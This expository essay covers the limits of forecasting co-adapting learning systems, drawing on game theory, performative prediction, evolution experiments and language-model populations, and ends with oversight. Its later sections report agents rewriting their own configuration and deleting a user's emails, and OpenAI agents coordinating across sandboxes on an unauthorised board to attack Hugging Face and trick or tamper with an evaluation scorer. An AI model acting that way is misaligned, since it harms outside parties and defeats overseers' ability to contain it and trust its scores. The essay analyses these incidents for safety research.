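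The theorem also limits only what the players can learn. Foster and Young point to fictitious play, in which each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing each move as often as in the past, and plays the best response. In matching pennies, the frequencies of the moves converge to the equilibrium, although the players never learn to forecast each other's next move. An outside observer could predict these frequencies, and one who knew both players' payoffs and learning rules could predict play much better.

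### Equilibrium as a forecast

Economists often forecast behaviour by solving a game for its equilibrium and expecting play to end there. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show without assuming rational players that this can fail even when there is only one equilibrium. They study "uncoupled" learning, in which a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Their theorem covers uncoupled learning rules that are smooth and deterministic, depend only on the current state, and make small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. No such rule converges to the equilibrium in every game that has only one.

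One example has three players with two actions each. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Each player earns 1 for succeeding, and in the only equilibrium all three choose each action half the time. If the third player instead earns about 1.04 for one of the two ways of differing from the first, then in equilibrium the first must play one action 51 per cent of the time to keep the third indifferent, while the other two still mix evenly.

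A rule that always finds the equilibrium must let the first player rest at 51 per cent in the altered game. But under an uncoupled rule, the first player can't respond to the change in the third player's payoff, so the first player must also rest at 51 per cent in the original game whenever the other two mix evenly. Nothing pushes the first player directly back to an even mix, and the same is true of the other two. The growth rates of small deviations add up to the sum of these direct effects, which is zero. The rates can't all be negative, so the equilibrium can't be stable in the required sense.

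The theorem allows exceptions in special families of games. Players who know their game is zero-sum can work out each other's payoffs from their own, and some uncoupled rules converge in such games, including matching pennies. The straight-line rule that Biggar and colleagues describe is not uncoupled, because the players need everyone's payoffs to calculate the equilibrium they are heading for. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, also found that random experimentation and some memory can help players reach equilibrium. Remembering the last two rounds is enough if a pure equilibrium exists.

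Players who never reach an equilibrium may still be easy to predict, for example if they repeat a regular cycle. Anyone who knows the payoffs and the learning rules can calculate their path. The theorem therefore rules out only the shortcut of solving the game and assuming that learning will lead to the solution.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing one can make it false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a correct public forecast can exist if people's response to it is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion about election polls the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast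 and p is the resulting outcome. The forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

Suppose P is the forecast share of drivers who will take a certain road, and the actual share is

R(P) = 0.9 − 0.6P

because people avoid a road that they expect to be busy. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to an actual share of 42 per cent, so it defeats itself. A forecast of 56.25 per cent leads to a share of exactly 56.25 per cent.

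Such a point always exists if R is continuous and stays between 0 and 1. The difference R(P) − P can't be negative when P is 0 or positive when P is 1, so it must be zero for some P from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The argument doesn't apply to matching pennies because the response is not continuous. The first player switches from always playing heads to always playing tails as the forecast probability of heads passes one half.

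A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster must know R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. According to Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

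### Retraining until the forecast fits

A forecaster who does not know how people will respond can publish a forecast, see what happens and try again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when this works. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

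A model with parameters θ leads to data with a distribution D(θ). The forecaster fits a new model to that data, puts it into use and repeats the process:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

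ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in θ. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with θ or with the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

If the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the road example ε is 0.6. A forecaster who first publishes 80 per cent observes 42 per cent, publishes that and observes 64.8, then publishes 64.8 and observes 51.1. The forecasts converge to 56.25. If each extra percentage point in the forecast deterred a full percentage point of drivers, the forecasts would alternate forever between two values.

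Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, much as in matching pennies. No forecast is stable, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A forecaster can handle such jumps by randomising the forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts, which match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. In the example with a jump, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The outcome is 1 after the lower forecast and 0 after the higher one, so the errors cancel on average, but every forecast is wrong by 0.51. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass even very demanding tests of calibration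 while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that any online algorithm converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Where no single forecast is stable, the algorithm could converge only to a random mixture of forecasts. Similarly, in matching pennies, the players' average strategies converge while their current strategies keep changing.

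A stable forecast may not have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast gives heads a probability of 75 per cent, which matches the true probability. A forecast of 83 per cent raises the true probability only to 77 per cent, but the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the outcome has become less uncertain. A forecaster who wanted the smallest error would therefore overstate the probability of heads. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the largest error.

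These results are a good answer to the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves, but they cover only part of co-adaptation. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same distribution of data. This may be reasonable for drivers with settled habits, but an opponent who is still learning may respond to the same forecast differently next month, so the stable point can move.

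### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper described another limit on prediction in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what science will discover. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge.

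A logical point supports the second premise, although the premise sounds too strong. A prediction that states the full content of a discovery already contains the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of a Stone Age person who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person must say what a wheel is, and has then invented it. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

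One predictor can still predict what another will discover. If researchers had run an exact copy of the hide-and-seek simulation on a faster computer, with the same random numbers, the copy would have reached box surfing first, and they could have predicted the original agents' discovery in full. Popper's point applies to humanity as a whole because we have no faster copy of humanity to consult.

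Popper's argument also allows people to predict that a discovery will happen without predicting what it will be. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict defeat without knowing the moves. Similarly, someone could have bet that the seekers would find a way to counter the locked ramps without knowing what it would be, although Baker and colleagues, who built the simulation, expected none. If Popper is right, people cannot forecast their own discoveries in detail, but they can still estimate the probability of a discovery that solves a stated problem.

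### Uses that nobody can list

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make a more sweeping claim in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. To predict a planet's path, a physicist first chooses a phase space, which contains every possible combination of the relevant quantities, such as position and momentum. Equations of motion then describe how the planet moves through this space. Longo and colleagues argue that in biology the relevant quantities include the functions of an organism's parts, and that evolution keeps adding new ones.

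Kauffman often uses the example of the swim bladder, an air-filled organ that helps fish control their depth. He traces it to the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one. The bladder would make this possible without causing it, a relationship Longo and colleagues call enablement.

Longo and colleagues hold that no algorithm can list all the possible uses of a part, so nobody can state the phase space of evolution in advance, and without a phase space nobody can write equations of motion. Even if someone had the equations, they couldn't solve them, because they couldn't state in advance the niches in which selection takes place. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law determines the evolution of life, although they accept that physics may explain how an existing heart works.

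Longo and colleagues base part of their case on the number of possibilities. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long, so life can have tried only a tiny share of them. But a program could list them all in alphabetical order, given enough time. The researchers acknowledge that unexplored possibilities are not enough to support their conclusion. Cooling glass also reaches only some of its possible arrangements, yet physicists can describe it in a fixed phase space.

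The hide-and-seek simulation is a useful test of the rest of the argument. Its phase space is fixed and consists of the positions and speeds of the agents and objects, which objects are locked, and the numbers that make up the neural networks and the training algorithm's memory. The program serves as the equations of motion. None of these quantities is called "shelter" or "surfing", and the researchers could not have listed every useful strategy beforehand. Even so, the program and the random numbers it received determined what the agents would do. The lack of a list of uses therefore means that nobody can write the laws in terms of uses, but there can still be laws for the underlying states.

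Longo and colleagues object to reducing biology to its smallest parts in this way. They argue that mutations can be quantum events with no definite cause. They also argue that because selection acts on whole organisms, a description of the molecules does not identify the quantities that matter. The first argument is weaker because, even if random mutations limit a forecast to probabilities, these could still cover a fixed set of states. The second applies even to hide-and-seek, since someone with a complete record of every position would still have to recognise which positions form a shelter.

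Any use that a person could describe in writing appears in a list of all possible texts, so the claim that uses cannot be listed also needs qualifying. There may, however, be no method for picking out the descriptions that will turn out to matter. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved a result of this kind for systems whose adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, but they had an exact definition of "adapted". It is much harder to define exactly what counts as a function in a living thing.

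If Longo and colleagues are right, the limit applies to probabilities as well as detailed forecasts. A biologist could assign a 10 per cent probability to "a use that nobody has thought of", but could not divide that probability among the particular uses.

### Features that only simulation reveals

Mark Bedau, who helped develop evolutionary activity statistics, describes a milder limit in "Weak Emergence" (1997). He calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation.

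His examples include patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, spreads irregularly and settles down after 1,103 steps. People learned this by running the rules. By contrast, a pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can calculate that it will have moved a million cells after four million steps if nothing gets in its way.

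Weak emergence rules out only shortcuts to a prediction. Someone who knows the rules and the starting state can still predict the outcome by simulating the system, and a faster computer can do this before the original system gets there. Weak emergence is similar to computational irreducibility and just as hard to establish in a particular case, but it concerns large-scale features rather than exact states.

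Box surfing appears to fit Bedau's description. It followed from the simulation's rules, the starting networks and the random numbers, but the researchers discovered it only by running the training. The simulation produced only positions and movements, so a person still had to recognise what the seekers were doing. A forecaster could not use this method for life on Earth, because nobody can set up a second biosphere in the same state and run it ahead of the first.

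## What can still be forecast

A forecaster who can't predict each agent's next action may still be able to predict how often it will take each action, where play will end up, or what share of repeated runs will reach a given outcome. Some of these forecasts follow from the learning rule alone, while others come from running the same system many times and counting the results.

### Average play under no-regret learning

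When every player uses no-regret learning, the long-run averages must satisfy certain inequalities, even if play is chaotic from one round to the next. Let σ be the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurs, and uᵢ the payoff to player i. Then σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action b,

average of uᵢ under σ ≥ average of uᵢ if player i always plays b while the others keep to σ

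In other words, no player would gain by committing to a single action in advance.

By definition, a no-regret learner's average payoff over T rounds is at most r(T) below that of the best fixed action, where r(T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Let σ be the distribution of joint actions played over those rounds. Average payoffs over the rounds equal expected payoffs under σ, so if every agent is a no-regret learner, σ satisfies the inequalities that define a coarse correlated equilibrium to within r(T). As T grows, σ approaches the set of these equilibria, though it may not settle on any one of them.

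For multiplicative weights with n actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a step size tuned to the number of rounds T, the average regret r(T) is at most √(ln n / 2T). With 50 actions, that is 0.014 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0014 after a million. The forecast therefore becomes more precise over longer periods, whereas chaos makes individual rounds unpredictable beyond the forecast horizon. Publishing the forecast doesn't invalidate it, because the bound holds whatever the other players do.

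Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that guarantees about averages can hold whether play diverges, cycles or is chaotic, so they can't describe how play changes from day to day. How tightly they constrain the averages depends on the game. Matching pennies has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. In another game, two drivers choose between two roads each day, and each earns 1 if they choose different roads and 0 otherwise. The guarantees imply that they choose different roads on at least half the days, but the share could be anything from half to all, and either driver could favour either road.

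The set can even include play in which everyone needlessly wastes points. Suppose a win at rock, paper, scissors scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a draw scores 0, and players may also throw away 0.1 points a round. Two players always throw the points away, and they repeatedly cycle through rock, paper and scissors together, so they always draw. Each averages −0.1. Any fixed move without the waste would average (0 + 1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so neither player has any regret, although both could gain 0.1 a round by keeping their points. Replicator learners would soon stop wasting points, because each move played without the waste always gains share relative to the same move played with it. A forecaster who knows the particular learning rule can therefore often predict much more than the general guarantee implies.

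### Long-run statistics of chaotic systems

A standard example of chaos is the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x), a simple model of how a population changes from year to year. Small errors double on average every round, so an error of one in a million grows to one tenth in about 17 rounds. But from almost every starting point, x is below any level a for a share (2/π) arcsin √a of the time. It is therefore below 0.1 in about 20 per cent of rounds, and this forecast is as good for round 1,000,000 as for round 1,000.

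Learning systems rarely have such a formula, so forecasters have to estimate the shares from long simulations. A simulation that is too short can mislead. In Galla and Farmer's most complicated games, a move could almost vanish for long periods between bursts of use, and a simulation that ended during a quiet period would suggest that the move had died out. If a system has several attractors, the forecaster also needs to know which one it will reach.

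### An impossibility theorem for equilibrium forecasts

The traditional forecast of where play ends is a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled learning can fail to reach one, but left open whether players who know everyone's payoffs could do better. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow any learning rule that is deterministic, depends continuously on the current strategies and keeps players at rest at every Nash equilibrium. They prove that in some games no such rule converges to the equilibria. Their example has these payoffs, with the first player's given first:

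| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Its equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides, running from Top–Left through Top–Right, Centre–Right, Centre–Middle, Bottom–Middle and Bottom–Left, then back to Top–Left. The first player's payoff ranges from 1 to −1 around the loop, so even a correct forecast of "some equilibrium" would do little to narrow down the result.

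Milionis and colleagues define convergence using a height that depends on both players' strategies. The height must fall along every path outside the equilibria and be constant on each connected set of equilibria. If this game had such a height, every path would run downhill toward the loop of equilibria, so after enough time the rule would carry all possible strategies into a thin tube around the loop. The space of strategies has no holes, so we can stretch a sheet across the loop. The rule would carry the whole sheet into the tube without tearing it, while the sheet's edge would stay in place because it consists of resting points. But a thin tube around a loop has a hole in the middle, so no unbroken sheet inside the tube can span the loop. The height therefore can't exist.

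This is a strict definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc in which every interior point moves straight up until it reaches the rim, where all points rest. Every path ends on the rim, but the disc fails their test because paths lead from the bottom of the rim to the top, and both would need to have the same height. Tiny nudges could also push a point along the rim to the bottom, from where it would rise again, and this cycle could repeat endlessly. The theorem rules out convergence that withstands such nudges, but it does not rule out every rule whose undisturbed paths all end at an equilibrium.

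The example also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which are rare in games with randomly chosen payoffs. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues prove that players converge if they can first calculate one equilibrium and then move in a straight line toward it. Part of the problem remains even if approximate equilibria are accepted. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the 2022 version of the paper extends the theorem to approximations of up to about 0.09, and to games near the example that have no exact ties. This extension assumes that players rest at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to random rules, because players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long.

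### Sink equilibria

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose the set of chain recurrent states as a different forecast of long-run play. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. In matching pennies, every state is chain recurrent, so the forecast excludes nothing. In other games, the set can be very hard to calculate.

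*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler substitute. It represents each combination of pure strategies as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if a single player can make that change without losing payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that all lead to one another, with no arrow leading out of the group. The four outcomes of matching pennies form a single sink equilibrium. For the two drivers, each of the two ways of choosing different roads is a sink equilibrium by itself. The paper cites a theorem by Biggar and Shames that each chain recurrent set of replicator learning contains at least one sink equilibrium.

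A game may have several sink equilibria, so Hakim and colleagues calculate the probability that play ends in each one. They assume that players follow a noisy version of replicator learning. When the noise is small and play is near a combination of pure strategies, the probability that a particular improvement happens next is proportional to its gain.

Suppose two people earn 2 points each if they meet at A, 1 each if they meet at B and nothing if they miss each other. When one is at A and the other at B, the person at B can gain 2 by moving and the person at A can gain 1. They therefore meet at A with probability 2/3. If all four starting combinations are equally likely, they end up at A with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 58 per cent, and at B with probability of about 42 per cent.

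A computer can find the sink equilibria in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table, and can calculate the probabilities quickly when play starts from pure strategies. For mixed starting strategies, Hakim and colleagues estimate the probabilities by simulation and report that the estimates are quite accurate for reasonably large games. The main obstacle is that the table becomes impractically large as the number of players grows. Some games with many players have a much shorter description, but finding their sink equilibria from it can be intractable.

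The forecast doesn't specify when players will reach a sink or how they will move within it. *α-Rank*, a 2019 method for evaluating agents, also estimates how much time populations spend at each combination of strategies. In a game where two people prefer different events but want to attend together, it predicts that they will spend equal time together at each event and almost no time apart. Sink equilibria are most informative when they are small, but in competitive games, where cycles are common, a single sink may contain nearly every possible combination.

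### Replaying an arms race

When researchers can't predict an outcome from theory, they can estimate its probability by running the same system many times. If k of n independent runs reach the outcome, k/n estimates its probability p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Meteorologists use a similar method when they run a weather model from many slightly different starting points.

In 2012, Justin Meyer and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind with phage lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016) describe the procedure in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus*. The researchers kept virus and bacteria together in 96 flasks for 20 days, moving 1 per cent of each culture to fresh medium every day. The virus normally enters a cell through a surface protein called LamB. By day 8, bacteria that made less LamB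 had almost completely taken over in every flask. In 24 of the flasks, the virus then evolved the ability to enter through a different protein, OmpF, after an average of 12 days. Virologists had never seen this ability in decades of work on the virus.

The probability of the new ability, estimated from these runs, is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 35. That is a vague forecast for any one flask, but a forecaster could predict with much more confidence how the virus would gain the ability. Every virus that used OmpF had mutations in the same four narrow regions of one gene, J, which encodes the protein that attaches to the cell. Viruses with only three of the four required mutations could not use OmpF.

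The result also depended on changes in the bacteria. Burmeister and colleagues took viruses from six flasks four days before the new ability appeared and made them compete with the original virus. Four of the six had a greater advantage on resistant bacteria than on the original bacteria, so resistance had strengthened selection for the intermediate steps. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022) adds that the virus first acquires J mutations that make it better at infecting its original host, and that resistance favours the use of OmpF only once some of these mutations are present.

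Bacteria can also become resistant through mutations in the genes *manY* and *manZ*. These make it harder for the virus to get its DNA into the cell and can prevent the new ability from evolving. According to *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* (2024), mutations that reduce LamB usually come first, partly because a repetitive stretch of DNA makes the gene involved mutate often. Someone who knew which mutations had spread in a flask could therefore improve on the 25 per cent forecast.

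How repeatable evolution looks depends on the level of detail. *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution* (2015) describes replays with T3, another virus of *E. coli*. The bacteria tended to change the same genes, while the viruses repeated changes in the same codons and even single DNA letters. The bacteria became resistant by disabling an enzyme, which many different mutations can do, whereas the virus had to reshape a protein in a specific way. Orgogozo's *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (2015) finds a similar pattern across animals, plants and yeasts, where individual mutations are unpredictable but similar traits have often evolved through changes in the same genes.

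### Programs that converge in behaviour

The behavior of evolved computer programs also repeats more than the code that produces it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this using Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. They ran this process 96 times, each time starting against a different human-written warrior.

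To see how general the warriors had become, Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written warriors. Warriors from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of these opponents. Across the 96 runs, the warriors' results against each opponent also became more alike over successive rounds, but their code did not.

The convergence was weak and showed up only when many runs were combined. The fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model, which may have steered them toward similar strategies, although simple copying is unlikely because the code remained varied. Some of the convergence could also be automatic, because warriors that beat nearly every opponent must have similar results.

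Kumar and colleagues then tried to predict a warrior's share of wins and ties from its code. They used a standard model to turn the code into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear formula to predict the share from those numbers. On warriors held back for testing, the formula explained 46 per cent of the variation, so its typical error was about 73 per cent as large as the error from guessing the average every time. The formula is still a partial shortcut, because measuring the share directly takes 317 simulated battles of 80,000 steps each.

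### Conventions among language models

The Core War runs all had conflict built in. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that gain by agreeing. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The underlying models did not change, so the agents adapted only through this short memory.

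With three of the four language models tested, the whole population agreed on a letter by about round 15. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. In a theoretical version of the game, every letter is equally likely to win, but the language models favoured some letters over others.

This bias could arise even when individual agents showed none. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose almost evenly between them in their first interaction. By the third, they favoured M because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The bias would not have shown up in tests of agents without memory, but it did in repeated runs of the whole group.

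Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, which always used the rival letter, it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and on which letter the population had adopted. With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent, so a forecast based on human groups could be badly wrong.

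Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents still have to adapt to the choices they encounter, and that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model relies on what it has read about it. Further runs of the same experiment should give similar results either way, so the dispute matters mainly for forecasts about unfamiliar games, where training data would help less.

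The table compares the forecasts. Most of the experimental ones are regularities that researchers found afterwards rather than predicted. The test of Core War code comes closest to a real forecast, because researchers tested the formula on results they had not used to build it.

| What is forecast | Over what horizon | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Average play of no-regret learners | Improves with more rounds | Within 0.014 after 10,000 rounds with 50 actions, but may allow very different kinds of play |
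| Share of time that x′ = 4x(1 − x) spends below a level | Unlimited | Exact for almost every starting point |
| Which sink equilibrium play reaches | The long run, with no date | As probabilities, which say little if one sink contains everything |
| Whether phage lambda learns to use OmpF | 20 days | 25 per cent of flasks |
| Where the virus mutates if it does | 20 days | The same four regions of one gene every time |
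| A Core War program's success, from its code | 317 battles | 46 per cent of the variation |
| Whether language-model agents agree on a letter | About 15 rounds | Correct for three of four models; the fourth was slower |
| How large a minority can overturn the agreement | 30 rounds for most models | No general figure; between 2 and 67 per cent |

### Outcomes too rare for the sample

The chance that an outcome with probability p does not appear in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An outcome that occurs once in 96 runs on average therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 96 runs. If an outcome never appears in 96 runs, a researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3 per cent. For n runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

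A long experiment with *E. coli* shows how easily researchers could miss an important evolutionary change. The experiment involves no virus, so it isn't a case of hosts and parasites adapting to each other. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes twelve initially identical populations founded in 1988. Their food contained glucose and citrate, but the bacteria could not initially use the citrate. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to consume it. According to the LTEE website, none of the others had done so after almost 60,000 generations.

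With only six of the twelve populations, the researchers would have had an even chance of never seeing the new ability. If they had stopped all twelve at 30,000 generations, they would have recorded no cases. More runs of that length might not have helped, because an innovation that needs a long series of earlier changes may hardly ever appear in short runs.

Repeated runs can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will produce a kind of outcome that nobody has seen or described. The estimate is the share of past runs whose outcome occurred exactly once. If 6 of 96 runs each ended in a way that no other run did, the estimate is 6/96, or about 6 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

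This estimate depends on how researchers classify outcomes. If they sorted the 96 flasks of phage lambda by whether the virus could use OmpF, they would find two common outcomes and the estimate would be zero. But nearly every flask might be unique if they sorted by the complete DNA sequences of the virus and bacteria, and the estimate would then be close to 100 per cent.

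## What unpredictability means for oversight

People who decide whether to release an AI system must also consider rare outcomes. Even if a system never breaks a safety rule in 3,000 test runs, the probability of a violation could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a released system that runs 100,000 times a day would break the rule about 100 times a day. This estimate assumes that the system and its surroundings stay as they were during the test, but when agents co-adapt, both change.

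### Tests that go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that developers can't establish the safety of an open-ended system once and for all. Let h(A) be the harm that an artefact A would cause. An overseer who has seen the artefacts up to time t estimates the risk from a future one as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | what the overseer knows at time t]

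and accepts it if the risk is at most ε. Certification fails over time if there are later times t′ < t* for which

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε.

This formula leaves out the worst case, in which the later artefact looks safe at time t but turns out not to be. Both risks in the formula are estimated at time t, so the overseer already expects the later artefact to be too dangerous and can plan to stop the system first. Novelty alone implies neither kind of failure, since a program that writes increasingly strange poems may be impossible to predict and still do no harm.

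Sheth and colleagues cite two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. In one, the agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In the other, it began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and the software discarded an instruction to ask first. Neither case involved co-adaptation, but a short test before release could easily have missed both problems.

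Other failures appear only when agents interact, but Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still test AI systems in isolation. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network, and agents that serve their own users faithfully can still conflict if those users' interests differ. In one harmless example, language-model agents showed no preference between two letters when tested alone but favoured one as a group.

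The destabilising dynamics that Hammond and colleagues list are feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions (sudden changes in how a whole group behaves) and distributional shift, where agents face situations unlike those they learned from. Co-adaptation by itself produces distributional shift. Hammond and colleagues recommend more open-ended simulations of groups and studies of how well these simulations match real deployments. They also call for work on monitoring, stabilising and regulating groups of adaptive agents.

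Testing groups soon takes a lot of work, however. Fifty different agents can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and more than two million groups of five. Each time an agent changes, the results for every group that includes it may go out of date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The investigators were two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

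According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each ran in its own sandbox meant to isolate it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from one internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. The agents most often joined to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

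The evidence that the agents coordinated is strong. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and some gave up on their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

The agents also co-adapted in the weak sense that they changed their behaviour in response to one another, as did the language-model agents that agreed on a letter. They may not meet a stricter definition, because none of the changes Greenblatt describes required retraining. An agent could read a message and act on it.

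These events also do not establish an arms race, which needs an opponent that improves too. Greenblatt reports that the agents mistakenly thought the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated, and that they worked together on many ways to make cheating look legitimate. They were therefore responding largely to an imagined defence.

A slower kind of co-adaptation may have occurred during training. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that used the boards earned higher rewards, training would have made later versions more likely to use them, and those versions would have met other agents that also used them. The investigation covered little beyond the week of the attack, so it can't confirm this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents for root causes, including whether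 particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Researchers could adapt the replayed-parasite experiment from Avida to a closed simulation by giving new agents a recording of an earlier group's messages instead of a live board. If the new agents got just as far as a live group, shared information would be enough to explain the result. If the live group got further, the agents' responses to one another must have mattered. To test for the slower process, researchers could compare models trained with and without the chance to exchange messages.

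Even if the agents did co-adapt, a week of work on a few related goals is weak evidence of open-endedness. The incident is much better evidence for Hammond and colleagues' warning about testing agents in isolation, because no test of a single agent could have revealed an effort involving 700 of them. It also counts against the hope discussed by Sheth and colleagues that groups of agents will regulate themselves by learning to cooperate, since these agents cooperated well in attacking another company.

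### Creativity against control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary machine learning because designers influence its results only indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer chooses incentives and an environment, and hopes something useful emerges.

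In an open-ended system, what the designer wants, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, imagining that its aim was to produce beneficial intelligence. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it produced people who have desires of their own and use birth control. They don't see this divergence as simply a failure, because they think nearly everything of moral worth in human life depends on it. Tying agents tightly to their reward would therefore give a designer more control over them, but it might prevent the most valuable results.

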